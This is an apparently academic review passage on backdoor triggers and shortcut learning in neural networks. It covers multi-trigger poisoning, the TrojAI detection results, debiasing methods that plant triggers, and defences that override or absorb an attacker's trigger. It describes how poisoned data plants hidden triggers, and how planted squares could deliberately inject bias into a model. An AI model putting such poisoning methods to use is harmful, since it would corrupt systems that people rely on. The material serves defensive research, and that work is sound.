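The word filter generally still worked when less of the data was poisoned. On a question-answering dataset with 1% of the data poisoned by rephrasing, it reduced the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 4.4%. Two defences that looked for unusual internal features left the rate at 87.0% and 83.8%. The approach suits text because words provide a ready list of candidate cues, which pixels do not. Even for text, the defender has to guess which properties to count.

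### Several triggers at once

Some defences against image backdoors use "shortcut" in a narrower sense, and look for one target class that images from other classes can reach with an unusually small change. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of putting many triggers in one dataset. They planted ten kinds in CIFAR-10, including a single pixel, a patch, a blended pattern and a warp, with each kind in 1% of the training images.

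When all ten triggers had the same target class, their average success rate across four networks was 98.5%, with a clean accuracy of 95.7%. In another version, each triggered image received the label of the next class in the list, so every class became a target, and the average success rate was 88.0%. A defence that looks for one unusually easy class cannot find one in this case, because all the classes are easy to reach.

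The attack needs enough poisoned data. When the poisoned images for all ten triggers made up only 0.2% of the total, the average success rate was 33.3% with one target class and 3.0% with the shifted labels.

Triggers planted one after another also interfered with each other. The single-pixel trigger succeeded 91.9% of the time when it was new, 41.0% after the researchers planted a patch trigger and 2.5% after they planted another. But a later trigger could restore an earlier one. The patch trigger's success rate had fallen to 45%, and planting a trigger that varied from image to image brought it back to 100%. The researchers suspect this happened because the two triggers had similar pixel patterns.

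Li and colleagues report that none of the four detection methods they tested accurately identified the targets, though they had some success when all triggers shared one class. No removal method fully eliminated any trigger. Several equally strong triggers would also conflict with the assumption of a single strongest feature, although a defender could perhaps remove one, retrain and search again. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test this case.

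### Planted marks as stand-ins for natural shortcuts

Researchers who study natural shortcuts can plant a cue themselves. Like attackers who plant triggers, they then know exactly which images contain the cue and can add it to any test image. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, used this approach to imitate the hospital tokens on chest X-rays. They assigned a symbol to each of five conditions and added symbols to 90% of the training images. In nine out of ten of these images, the symbols matched the patient's conditions, and in the rest they matched the conditions the patient did not have.

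The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. They trained one group of networks directly on the diagnostic labels and another to match each X-ray with the radiologist's written report, which they hoped would discourage the networks from using visual cues that the text didn't mention. They then trained both groups further on a small set of X-rays without symbols.

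| Network trained on X-rays with symbols | No symbols in the test | Symbol only on patients with the condition | Symbol only on patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from labels | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Learned from labels, then further training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Learned from reports, then further training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

An AUC of 0.001 means that the network ranked nearly every pair of patients in the wrong order, even though it did well on ordinary X-rays. Further training on clean images hardly helped. The two-input model predicts this, because examples without the trigger don't change the trigger's weight. Learning from reports reduced the reliance on symbols but did not remove it.

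Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their symbols probably predict the label more strongly than cues in typical data do. The symbols are also far more common than most triggers. The experiment shows that the training method can affect how much a network relies on a cue, but the amount may be quite different for a faint hospital mark or a rare backdoor.

### What the TrojAI programme achieved

The longest test of backdoor detection so far comes from TrojAI, which began in 2020 and added work on removing backdoors in 2022. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on clean and poisoned models the teams had not seen. The models covered images, text, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity.

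The two main approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the defender had other models for comparison, but it became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion takes more computation and was arguably the most successful approach, especially in later rounds with larger models. In the two rounds where the organisers analysed combinations of detectors, combining several teams' detectors worked better than using any one team's.

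Detectors often overfitted to the conditions of a particular round. Many were sensitive to changes in the learning rate, the number of training epochs or the type of trigger, and moving a method from images to text took substantial work. Reese and colleagues also consider complete backdoor removal an unsolved problem, since a repaired model may keep some of its weaknesses. They consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language models, which have too many possible inputs to search.

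The programme did not establish how often detectors mistake natural shortcuts for backdoors. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models caused false alarms in at least half of the teams' best detectors. In some rounds, these models had undergone stronger adversarial training than the other clean ones, but the organisers did not establish that this was the cause. Reese and colleagues conclude in one chapter that natural weaknesses often led to false alarms. In another, they infer from the traffic-sign patches that such weaknesses did not seem to distort the programme's results. But the patches came from round 11, where only one of the 108 clean models had caused false alarms in that many detectors, so they are weak evidence about the rounds in which false alarms were common.

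## Replacing a harmful cue with one the designer controls

Palepu and Beam planted symbols on X-rays to study how networks come to rely on a cue. Other researchers have planted cues to make a network rely less on a harmful one. A standard example of the problem is a classifier trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. If most of the blond people in its training pictures are women, it learns to use gender as well as hair. Gender is a bias attribute here, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but should not affect the prediction.

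A common remedy, adversarial debiasing, trains the classifier together with a second network, which is trained to predict gender from the classifier's internal features. The classifier is trained to make this prediction fail while also lowering its own loss. These objectives conflict because information about gender helps the classifier fit the training labels. *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to avoid the conflict, called Shortcut Debiasing, which supplies gender separately during training in a form that the designer can neutralise afterwards.

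### Measuring the bias

The main measure compares how often the classifier answers "blond" for women and for men with the same true hair colour:

bias = ½ (|a_w − a_m| + |b_w − b_m|)

- a_w and a_m are the percentages of blond women and blond men that the classifier labels blond.
- b_w and b_m are the same percentages for women and men who are not blond.

Suppose a classifier labels as blond 90% of blond women, 50% of blond men, 10% of other women and 2% of other men. Its bias is the average gap between women and men across the two hair-color groups, (40 + 8)/2 = 24 percentage points.

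Fair accuracy is the accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from all four groups. For the same classifier, it is the average of 90%, 50%, 90% and 98%, or 82%. An ordinary test set with few blond men would give a higher figure. On the real hair-colour task, a normally trained network scored 91.6% on a test set with the same mix as the training data and 78.8% on a balanced one.

### A removable copy of the bias attribute

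The simple version of Shortcut Debiasing works like this:

1. Part of the network, the encoder, turns each training image into a list of features.
2. The designer attaches more numbers to this list, all zeros for one gender and all ones for the other.
3. The final part of the network, the head, predicts the label from the combined list. Training adjusts the encoder and the head together.
4. At test time, the designer attaches the average of the two sets of numbers, 0.5 throughout, to every image.

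The attached numbers carry the same information about gender as the face does, in a much simpler form. If the head gets this information from the numbers, training puts less pressure on the encoder to extract it from the face. Setting the numbers to 0.5 for everyone then removes the difference between the groups, and the designer doesn't need to know anyone's gender at test time.

On hair colour, this cut the gender bias from 40.82 to 10.09 and raised fair accuracy from 78.77% to 91.53%. On a second task, predicting whether a face is labelled "attractive", the bias fell only from 26.24 to 24.06. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the network was ignoring the attached numbers. To check, they swapped the male and female numbers for each test image and measured the average change in the probability of the correct label. The change was 0.26 for hair colour and 0.01 for attractiveness.

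So a network does not always rely on the simpler cue. Here, switching to the attached numbers would also have helped little, because they contained no information about gender that the face did not. The network had started from weights trained on other images, which may already have produced features correlated with gender.

#### Forcing the network to use the copy

In the full version, training also adjusts the attached numbers. The researchers measure how much these numbers, p, contribute to the score Y_c for each class c by comparing them with a random set, called the anchor:

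α_c = Y_c(x, p) − Y_c(x, anchor)

An extra training step then changes p and the head to increase

exp(α_t) / (the sum of exp(α_c) over all classes c)

where t is the correct label. Ordinary training and this step alternate. At test time, every image again gets the average of the two sets of numbers.

Zhang and colleagues justify this with Bayes' rule. For an image x of a person in group b,

P(t | x) = [P(x | t, b) / P(x | b)] × P(t | b)

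The paper traces the bias to the last factor, how common the label is in the group. If the attached numbers supply this factor, the network no longer needs to get it from the face. The paper makes the stronger claim that the network learns the biased information only from the attached numbers, but the argument doesn't rule out that the encoder keeps extracting gender.

The match with P(t | b) also depends on whether the formula averages the fraction or its logarithm. Suppose 80% of the pictures in a group have the label "yes" and α is the same for all of them. The average of the fraction, as printed, is highest when the attached numbers point to "yes" with certainty. The average of its logarithm, which classifiers usually train on, is highest at a probability of 0.8, the value the argument requires.

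The experiments support the method better than the derivation does. The table shows results averaged over four tasks from CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 face images. The bias attribute is gender in two tasks and age in the other two.

| Training method | Bias | Fair accuracy | Accuracy on the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.72 | 79.74% | 86.01% |
| DI, a separate classifier for each group | 11.48 | 83.26% | 85.63% |
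| FSCL, which trains features to be alike across groups | 6.18 | 81.92% | 84.78% |
| Shortcut Debiasing, full version | 4.19 | 85.23% | 85.86% |

Much of the gain in fair accuracy comes from hair colour, where it rose by 13 points, compared with two to four in the other tasks. Methods without a planted cue sometimes came close to Shortcut Debiasing. On another dataset, with ethnicity as the bias attribute, bias was 15.70 with ordinary training, 1.62 with separate classifiers and 0.96 with Shortcut Debiasing.

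### Two biases that cancel

In *Backdoor for Debias*, Wu, He and colleagues (2023) leave the network's use of gender in place and plant a second bias to cancel it. Jitao Sang co-wrote both this paper and *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing*, so the two are not independent evidence for planted cues.

An attacker's trigger nearly always appears with the target class in the poisoned data, but a designer can weaken that link. Wu and colleagues put a trigger on 5% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and gave only some of these images the target label. The trigger lowered accuracy more at test time when a larger share of these images had the target label.

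They then planted triggers that predicted the label exactly as well as gender did. If men made up 30% of the pictures labelled "wavy hair", for instance, they put a red square on a random 30% of those pictures and a blue square on the rest. They did the same for the pictures without the label, using the proportion of men there. Because the squares were assigned at random, their colour did not depend on the person's gender among pictures with the same label. Across 67 tasks, with gender or age as the bias attribute, the squares caused a bias very similar to the one caused by the attribute itself.

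The network here used the planted cue without any extra training step, although Zhang and colleagues' network had ignored theirs on one task. This is probably because a red square on a woman's picture provides evidence that her gender does not, so using both cues lowers the loss more than using either alone. If the planted cue exactly copied gender, using both would not lower the loss any further.

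At test time, the researchers reversed the triggers, putting the blue square on images of men and the red one on images of women. The network had learned to respond to the blue square much as it responded to images of women. On the attractiveness task, the gender bias fell from 25.83 to 2.79 and fair accuracy rose from 75.92% to 77.95%.

#### The cancellation in numbers

Suppose half of the training pictures have the label "yes". Women appear in 80% of the "yes" pictures and 40% of the "no" pictures:

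P(female | yes) = 0.8 and P(female | no) = 0.4

The log-odds of "yes", the natural logarithm of P(yes)/P(no), start at zero because the two labels are equally common. Gender changes them before the classifier uses any other feature.

female: ln(0.8 / 0.4) = +0.69

male: ln(0.2 / 0.6) = −1.10

In probabilities, that is 0.67 for a woman and 0.25 for a man. Now let the blue square appear on 80% of the "yes" pictures and 40% of the "no" pictures, at random with respect to gender. Blue adds 0.69 and red subtracts 1.10. With the triggers reversed at test time, the sums agree:

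| | From gender | Square added | From the square | Total | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.69 | red | −1.10 | −0.41 | 0.40 |
| Man | −1.10 | blue | +0.69 | −0.41 | 0.40 |

The remaining −0.41 makes "no" slightly more likely for everyone. It creates no gap between the groups, but it can reduce accuracy unless the designer adjusts the classifier's threshold for answering "yes".

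Adding the numbers this way assumes that gender, the square and the task evidence are independent once the label is known. Random placement ensures this for the square, but gender and the task evidence may still be related, since the same hair colour may look different on men and women in the photographs, for instance because of differences in hair length.

The network must also learn both cues at full strength. If it gave the square only half its proper weight, the totals would be +0.14 for a woman and −0.75 for a man, leaving half of the original gap. If a face gives the network no clear indication of gender, gender contributes nothing to the total, but the designer still adds a square based on the person's recorded gender. The total is then −1.10 for a woman and +0.69 for a man, so the original gap returns with the groups reversed.

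Giving women blue squares and men red ones would double the bias, to +1.39 and −2.20. Anyone who can add squares to the pictures could deliberately bias the network this way. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) studies such attacks on text classifiers.

### "Backdoor adjustment" is an unrelated term

Both papers on planted cues appeal to backdoor adjustment, a method from causal inference. The name has nothing to do with planted triggers. In causal inference, a backdoor path is an indirect connection between two variables through a third that affects both. For example, people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often because smoking leads to both. The adjustment compares people with the same smoking habits and then averages over those habits. In the notation used for faces, it is

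P(T | do(X)) = the sum of P(T | X, b) P(b) over all groups b

where T is the prediction, X stands for the task features, and do(X) means that someone sets X from outside instead of merely observing it.

In the example above, 60% of all the pictures show women. With no task evidence, the adjusted probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.50 for everyone. Shortcut Debiasing saves computation by averaging the attached numbers instead of the predictions. If the log-odds depend linearly on those numbers, the halfway value gives log-odds of (0.69 − 1.10)/2 = −0.20, or a probability of 0.45. Most of the difference between 0.45 and 0.50 comes from weighting the genders equally when more of the pictures show women. Weighting them by their actual shares would give 0.49.

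In this example, reversed triggers do not have quite the same effect as an average input, although Wu and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent. The contributions add up to −0.41 instead of averaging to −0.20. Both methods still treat the groups alike, which matters more for fairness than the exact value. The adjustment can only average over information that the designer controls. If Zhang and colleagues' network still infers gender from the face, averaging the attached numbers does not remove that information.

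### Passing the result to a network without triggers

Reversed triggers have an obvious drawback, because someone has to know each person's gender at test time to choose the square. Wu and colleagues solve this with distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher receives each training picture with the reversed trigger, and the student receives the same picture without a square. Training reduces the difference between their outputs:

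‖M_t(x′) − M_s(x)‖

Here M_t is the teacher, M_s is the student, x is the plain picture, and x′ is the picture with the square. After training, the student classifies plain pictures and needs no squares or gender labels.

Over six CelebA tasks, the average bias fell from 20.37 to 4.55, and average fair accuracy rose from 77.42% to 78.57%. Undersampling, which removes training pictures until the groups balance, gave a bias of 10.51 and almost the same fair accuracy as ordinary training. The gains in accuracy were uneven. With wavy hair as the task and age as the bias attribute, the bias fell from 5.33 to 0.58, but fair accuracy also fell, from 78.40% to 74.62%.

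The method worked with five network designs, including two vision transformers. It also worked on tables of medical and income data, where an extra column with a zero or a one served as the trigger. On the income data, it only slightly outperformed undersampling, with a bias of 3.41 against 4.50 and a fair accuracy of 79.23% against 78.94%.

Some of the reporting makes these results hard to assess. For attractiveness, Wu and colleagues report the same bias and accuracy, down to the standard deviations, for the network with reversed triggers and for the distilled student. Two different networks are unlikely to agree so exactly. They also saved the teacher after every epoch and used test pictures to choose the best version, and chose the student the same way, which makes the final scores somewhat optimistic.

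#### Does the student still respond to the triggers?

To find out, Wu and colleagues added squares to test pictures and measured fair accuracy again. These are some of their results for the attractiveness task:

| Test pictures | Ordinary network | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No squares | 75.45% | 69.93% | 78.31% |
| Blue square on everyone | 75.66% | 71.57% | 78.25% |
| Red square on everyone | 75.43% | 70.98% | 74.55% |
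| Men only, blue square | 79.69% | 79.52% | 79.80% |
| Men only, red square | 79.73% | 64.71% | 73.44% |

They conclude that the student relies on task features rather than the triggers. The blue square does make almost no difference to the student's score, but the red one lowers it by 3.8 points. For men, the choice of square changes the student's accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 14.8 for the teacher and almost nothing for the ordinary network. In the grey-hair task, the red square raises the student's score from 85.50% to 87.04%.

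The student is therefore much less sensitive to the squares than the teacher, but it still responds to them. It is unclear why, since it trained only on pictures without squares. A designer would have reason to test such a student with the triggers before using it, especially if outsiders could learn what the triggers look like.

### Other uses of a designer's trigger

Debiasing Backdoor Attack, an earlier method from 2022, exploits the fact that backdoors often lower clean accuracy slightly. The proposed explanation was "pseudo-deletion", in which triggered images affect the network somewhat as if they were missing from the training set. This fits Turner and colleagues' finding that the loss on poisoned images stayed high without the trigger.

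If so, a designer could reduce the influence of an over-represented group by adding triggers to some of its images. This would resemble undersampling but keep the images in the dataset. The method reportedly worked better than actually deleting images and matched or beat the best debiasing methods of the time, though the explanation for why it works was only preliminary. The method uses the trigger to weaken the evidence for the harmful link, whereas Backdoor for Debias leaves that evidence alone and uses the trigger to counteract it.

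Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski made misleading cues useless more directly in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023). They identified misleading objects in pictures of skin lesions and faces, such as rulers, dark frames and glasses, and inserted them at random during training. An object that appears equally often with every label no longer helps to predict the label. The measured bias fell by a factor of between two and more than 50, and the error rate hardly rose. The method works well for objects such as rulers, but it is harder to edit a photograph to change a person's gender.

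#### One pattern for everybody

*Fairness Reprogramming* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) deals with a finished classifier whose weights the designer cannot change. The designer adds the same pattern to every input, either as a patch or as a border around the image. Two aims determine the pattern:

minimise L_util + λ L_fair

L_util is the ordinary loss on the task. L_fair is high when a second network can predict a person's group from the classifier's output and the true label. λ sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy.

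In the cancellation example, adding the same square to everyone would shift both totals equally and leave the gap unchanged. The proposed explanation for how a constant pattern can still help is that it looks so strongly like one group that it outweighs the real evidence. Suppose a network's internal log-odds for "male" are −3 for a typical woman's face and +3 for a typical man's, or probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. A pattern that adds 10 to both gives 7 and 13, and both probabilities round to 1.00. If the rest of the network uses only this probability, it treats everyone as a man.

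The experiments provide some direct evidence for this. When the researchers placed their patterns on a black image, a separate classifier trained to recognise gender scored three of them between 0.80 and 0.92 for "male". One trigger for a model that rates how toxic comments are was the string "paul long course parish body", which a religion classifier scored 0.98 for "Christian". Adding it to a harmless sentence about Muslims lowered the predicted toxicity from 0.149 to 0.073.

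On the blond hair task, the method scored 10.5% lower on one measure of bias and 36.5% lower on another than a method that retrained the network, with similar accuracy. Tuning the pattern used a set of pictures a hundredth the size of the training set. The same pattern also worked on a second network trained from a different random starting point, so a designer could tune it on a substitute model.

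The method leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the bias returns as soon as someone removes the pattern. Larger patterns reduced the bias more but could lower accuracy. The theory applies only if the classifier has never trained on pictures with the pattern, because a classifier that had could learn to ignore the constant cue and use the real evidence again.

### Labels, and more than one bias

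All three methods that add a cue for a known bias attribute need labels for that attribute. Shortcut Debiasing and Backdoor for Debias need them for the training images, and *Fairness Reprogramming* needs them for the images used to tune the pattern. Such labels are expensive, and a designer can only collect them for a bias that someone has already noticed. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) say in *ShortcutProbe* that group labels also often miss subtle cues, such as a dependence on particular pixels. Their method needs neither group labels nor a planted cue. It searches a trained network's internal features for shortcuts, then retrains the network to rely less on them.

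Real datasets also contain several biases at once. Wu and colleagues say their method cannot yet handle this, because each attribute needs its own pair of triggers and triggers quickly lose effectiveness as more are added. Ten kinds of trigger did work well together in Li, He and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, so backdoors don't always weaken this way. But those triggers always appeared with the attacker's chosen label, whereas triggers that imitate a bias attribute predict the label much less reliably.

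The closest recent rival handles several attributes. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *BAdd*, also supply the harmful information during training. They add features that encode the bias attributes to the network's own features just before its final layer:

scores in training = W(h + b₁ + b₂ + … + b_M) + ρ

where h is the network's own list of features, b₁ to b_M encode M bias attributes, and W and ρ are the weights of the final layer. The designer then removes the added features and retrains only the final layer on h. The added features can come from labels or from a separate classifier that predicts the attributes.

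Their explanation concerns the few training pictures that contradict the bias, such as a digit on an unusual background colour in a set where each digit nearly always has its own colour. A batch with such pictures pushes the network away from relying on colour. This raises the loss on the many ordinary pictures, so the next few batches push the network back. When the added features already supply the colour, the loss on ordinary pictures stays low, so the exceptions can have a lasting effect on h.

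Sarridis and colleagues tested this on digits where both the background and the digit had misleading colours. At the strongest correlation, 99%, an ordinary network scored 25.5% on balanced test data, the best competing method 42.0% and BAdd 69.5%. On CelebA, they reversed the usual task and predicted gender, with lipstick and heavy make-up as the misleading cues. Accuracy on pictures that contradicted the make-up cue rose from 86.7% to 92.7%.

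Planting a cue was not always necessary. On the bird photographs, BAdd and a method that only retrains the final layer of an ordinary network both reached 92.9% accuracy in the worst group. But on pictures of cars where both the background and other objects were misleading, accuracy fell by 3.9 points with BAdd and by 45.2 with final-layer retraining. BAdd's accuracy on the original mix was 91.0%, however, compared with 96.7% for another method whose accuracy fell by 5.9 points.

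| Method | What the designer adds | What is present at test time | Bias labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut Debiasing | Numbers that copy the attribute | Their average, for every image | For the training images |
| Backdoor for Debias | Squares that copy the attribute's link to the label | Nothing, after distillation | For the training images |
| *Fairness Reprogramming* | One pattern that resembles a group | The same pattern, for every input | For the tuning images |
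| BAdd | Features that encode one or more attributes | Nothing, after retraining the final layer | For the training images, or a classifier that predicts them |

Giving a model the unwanted information during training and withdrawing it later is also the idea behind inoculation prompting in language models.

Independent replications of Shortcut Debiasing and Backdoor for Debias are hard to find. Sarridis and colleagues did not compare BAdd with either, and the two earlier papers did not compare their methods with each other. Differences between the three methods' scores may therefore come from the choice of tasks, data splits or tuning. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) describes inconsistent evaluation as an obstacle for the field. It offers common software with 12 methods and seven datasets, and other researchers can add their own.

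### Whether a smaller gap means better features

A low bias score does not show that a network relies on task features, since a classifier that gave everyone the same answer would have no gap between the groups. Wu and colleagues' teacher has a small gap only while two biases cancel each other out. Without the squares, its fair accuracy on attractiveness drops to 69.93%, lower than the ordinary network's.

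Fair accuracy is better evidence, because gender does not help to predict the label in a balanced test set. Its increase from 79.74% to 85.23% therefore means that Zhang and colleagues' networks made better use of something else, which may be the task features or may be another cue that predicts the label throughout CelebA. Hair colour is a more informative test than "attractive", since the "attractive" label records the annotators' opinions and it is not clear what its task features would be.

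Zhang and colleagues also plotted the encoder's features with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Men and women formed partly separate groups after ordinary training but not after Shortcut Debiasing. This agrees with their explanation, but a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the full set of features. Training a new classifier to predict gender from those features would be a stricter test.

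The evidence for BAdd is more direct, at least for digits. Sarridis and colleagues made ten copies of each test digit with different background colours and compared the network's features for them, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the features point in the same direction. When digit and colour were 99.9% correlated in training, the average score was 0.416 for an ordinary network and 0.973 for BAdd. Only the background colour differed between copies, so the result shows that BAdd's features barely depended on it. A comparable test for gender would require pairs of photographs that differ only in gender.

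Another common check is a heat map of the image regions that most affect a prediction. In *Fairness Reprogramming*, the highlighted region moved from the face to the hair after the researchers added their pattern, and BAdd's maps highlighted the bird instead of its background. These examples are a few selected pictures, and heat maps can miss some of the evidence a network uses. *What is Missing?* (2026) studied networks that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and had learned to use a coloured patch in the training pictures. A network can also use the patch's absence as evidence, but a map of a picture without a patch has no patch to highlight. Debiasing worked best when the researchers suppressed the use of both the patch's presence and its absence.

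Testing on clean data also cannot detect a bias that appears only when a trigger is present. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) describes such an attack on models that process both images and text. Accuracy is almost equal across groups on ordinary inputs, but the trigger lowers it for one group only. A designer who plants triggers to remove a bias has to rule out a similar result by measuring the gap between groups again with each trigger present.

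## Countering or absorbing an attacker's trigger

A designer who wants to remove a gender bias knows which attribute to copy, but someone who trains on images from an outside source doesn't know whether they contain a trigger, what it looks like or which class it leads to. Some defences work without this information by planting another trigger that overrides the attacker's. Others add a small extra path to the network that absorbs the trigger during training, and then remove the path.

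### A stamp that overrides the trigger

Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, proposed a defence called Non-Adversarial Backdoor, which applies the attacker's own steps to the poisoned images:

1. Flag a small share of the training images as suspicious (5% in the main experiments).
2. Guess the true class of each flagged image with a separate classifier.
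3. If the guess differs from the image's label, put a mark on the image, called the stamp, and use the guess as its new label.
4. Train the network as usual on the whole set.
5. Stamp every test image before classifying it.

The stamp was a black 2 × 2 pixel square in the upper left corner. To flag images, the researchers relied mostly on the loss falling early on poisoned images. The guesses came from a classifier trained on a verified 5% of the training data.

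The two-input model needs an extra term to reproduce this defence. Suppose the poisoned examples have brought the trigger's weight to 8, and let u be 1 if the stamp is present and 0 if it isn't. A stamp with a weight of −8 would cancel the trigger:

score = 4s + 8t − 8u

A negative example with the trigger and the stamp scores −4 + 8 − 8 = −4, as it should. But the defender stamps every test input, so a clean positive example scores 4 − 8 = −4 and comes out negative. The stamp has to act only when the trigger is there too:

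score = 4s + 8t − 8tu

A network with several layers can learn such a combination, but the training set doesn't teach it directly because it contains no stamped clean images with their correct labels. Liu and colleagues' networks seem to have learned it anyway, since in heat maps the stamp had a strong influence on images with the trigger and much less on clean ones. They suggest stamping some clean images without relabelling them as a possible improvement.

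The table gives averages over five attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on Tiny-ImageNet, all with a ResNet-18. Of the two earlier defences, NAD imitates a clean network's inner layers, and Anti-Backdoor Learning unlearns the images with the lowest loss.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet | Attack success, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
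| None | 94.02% | 99.45% | 64.42% | 99.61% |
| NAD | 89.00% | 3.90% | 60.67% | 4.25% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 90.04% | 2.67% | 58.18% | 0.23% |
| Non-Adversarial Backdoor | 92.44% | 0.52% | 62.81% | 0.87% |

The stamp's main advantage is in clean accuracy, but it did less well on robust accuracy. With the stamp on, the CIFAR-10 networks classified 73.0% of triggered images correctly, compared with 86.9% for Anti-Backdoor Learning, because they had learned from guessed labels, many of which were wrong.

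Liu and colleagues therefore also classify each test image with and without the stamp, and reject it if the two answers differ. The stamp should not change the answer for a clean image, but it should move the answer for a triggered image away from the attacker's target class. With this check, the system rejected or correctly classified 99.4% of triggered images. It also rejected 3.4% of clean images, most of which the network would have misclassified anyway.

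### How detection errors carry through

Suppose an attacker poisons 5,000 of 50,000 images in ten classes, none of them originally from the target class. The defender flags 2,500 images, of which 90% are poisoned. The defender's guesses of the flagged images' true classes are right 80% of the time, and the wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other nine classes.

| Flagged images | Number | Guess matches the label, so left alone | Stamped with the true class | Stamped with a wrong class |
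|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 2,250 | 50 | 1,800 | 400 |
| Clean | 250 | 200 | 0 | 50 |

Only the 50 stamped clean images train the network to misclassify clean images that carry the stamp, and each results from two mistakes, flagging a clean image as poisoned and then guessing its label wrong. Clean accuracy should therefore stay high if either the detection or the guesses are accurate, and Liu and colleagues found this when they varied the two separately. The attack success rate depended mostly on detection. A poisoned image trains the network to avoid the target class when the stamp is present even if its guessed label is wrong, so bad guesses mainly lower robust accuracy.

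The defender must also choose how many images to flag without knowing how many are poisoned. In tests with the input-aware attack, which gives each image its own trigger, 20% of the images were poisoned. When the defender flagged 1%, at most 500 of the 10,000 poisoned images could carry the stamp, and the attack still succeeded 82.2% of the time. Flagging 5% reduced this to 0.6%. When 1% of the images were poisoned and the defender flagged 10%, at least nine in ten flagged images were clean, and clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 90.7%.

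In label-consistent poisoning, the poisoned images already have correct labels, so an accurate guess at the label matches the given one and the defence does not stamp the image. The defence therefore works against this attack only when the guesses are wrong.

Stamping also leaves the attacker's backdoor in the network. Liu and colleagues point out that the stamp only suppresses it. Anyone who obtains the network and runs it on unstamped images can presumably still use the original trigger.

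### A defensive trigger without detection

A defender who builds the new trigger from trusted images does not need detection. *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) takes this approach. The defender marks trusted images and changes their labels by a reversible rule, such as moving each class to the next one in the list. At test time, the defender marks every image and reverses the rule on the network's output. The network should assign a marked bird to the class after "bird", which the defender converts back to "bird". If the image also carries the attacker's trigger, the defender's mark should override it.

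This avoids the errors in the table above but requires trusted images. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, gave it 10% of the training data when comparing it with their own method. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average success rate from 94.5% to 1.5% in a ResNet-18, but clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 81.7%. In a slightly different version of the same network, the attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time and clean accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 91.2%. Such a large difference in clean accuracy between closely related networks suggests that the settings were poorly suited to one of them.

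*SoK* independently tested 15 defences with their default settings. Proactive Defensive Backdoor was among the best on the MNIST digits, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it cut the success rate of attacks using simple patches and overlays to 1% or less. The average attack success rate on CIFAR-100 was much higher, at 36.7% when 1% of the images were poisoned and 22.0% when 5% were.

The figure is probably lower at the higher poisoning rate because the mix of attacks changed. Narcissus, a label-consistent attack and one of the hardest, could not poison more than 1% of the training data, because each class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100. On the full ImageNet collection, with 1,000 classes, the defence did not finish within ten hours.

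### A side branch that soaks up the trigger

Zhu and colleagues call their method Trapping and Removing. Before training, they add a side branch, which they call a "decoy shortcut", from the image to the network's final layer. Unlike a skip connection, the branch has its own weights and bypasses the whole main network. For a small 16-layer network, it has only two convolutional layers.

In a preliminary experiment, the side branch and the main network were trained together and their predictions were averaged. During the first few epochs, the side branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main network under all five attacks tested. A shallow path can detect a repeated pattern but is poor at recognising objects that vary in appearance, such as birds and ships.

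They also compared how strongly the loss depended on the outputs of each path. Before training, the two were about equal. Within six epochs, the loss on poisoned images depended more than 20 times as strongly on the side branch as on the main network under BadNets, and more than 1,000 times as strongly under some label-consistent attacks. For clean images, the two stayed equal.

The side branch's lead is temporary because the main network eventually learns the trigger too. When the researchers added the branch without measures to keep the two paths apart, attacks on the main network still succeeded 90.8% of the time on average after full training. Most of the method therefore aims to preserve the early difference between the two.

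#### Weighting by uncertainty

The combined prediction is a weighted average:

P(x) = w_o P_o(x) + w_h P_h(x)

where P_o is the main network's prediction and P_h the side branch's. The weights depend on the entropy of each prediction, a measure of its uncertainty:

E(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

w_o = E(P_o) / (E(P_o) + E(P_h)) and w_h = E(P_h) / (E(P_o) + E(P_h))

Here p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of the K classes. The less certain path gets the larger weight. For example, suppose the side branch gives two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the main network gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The entropies are then 0.06 and 0.61, and the main network's weight is 0.92.

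Some clean images are so easy that the side branch learns them early, and the main network would lose them when the branch is removed. The rule is meant to recover these images. It passes them back to the main network because the branch is certain about them.

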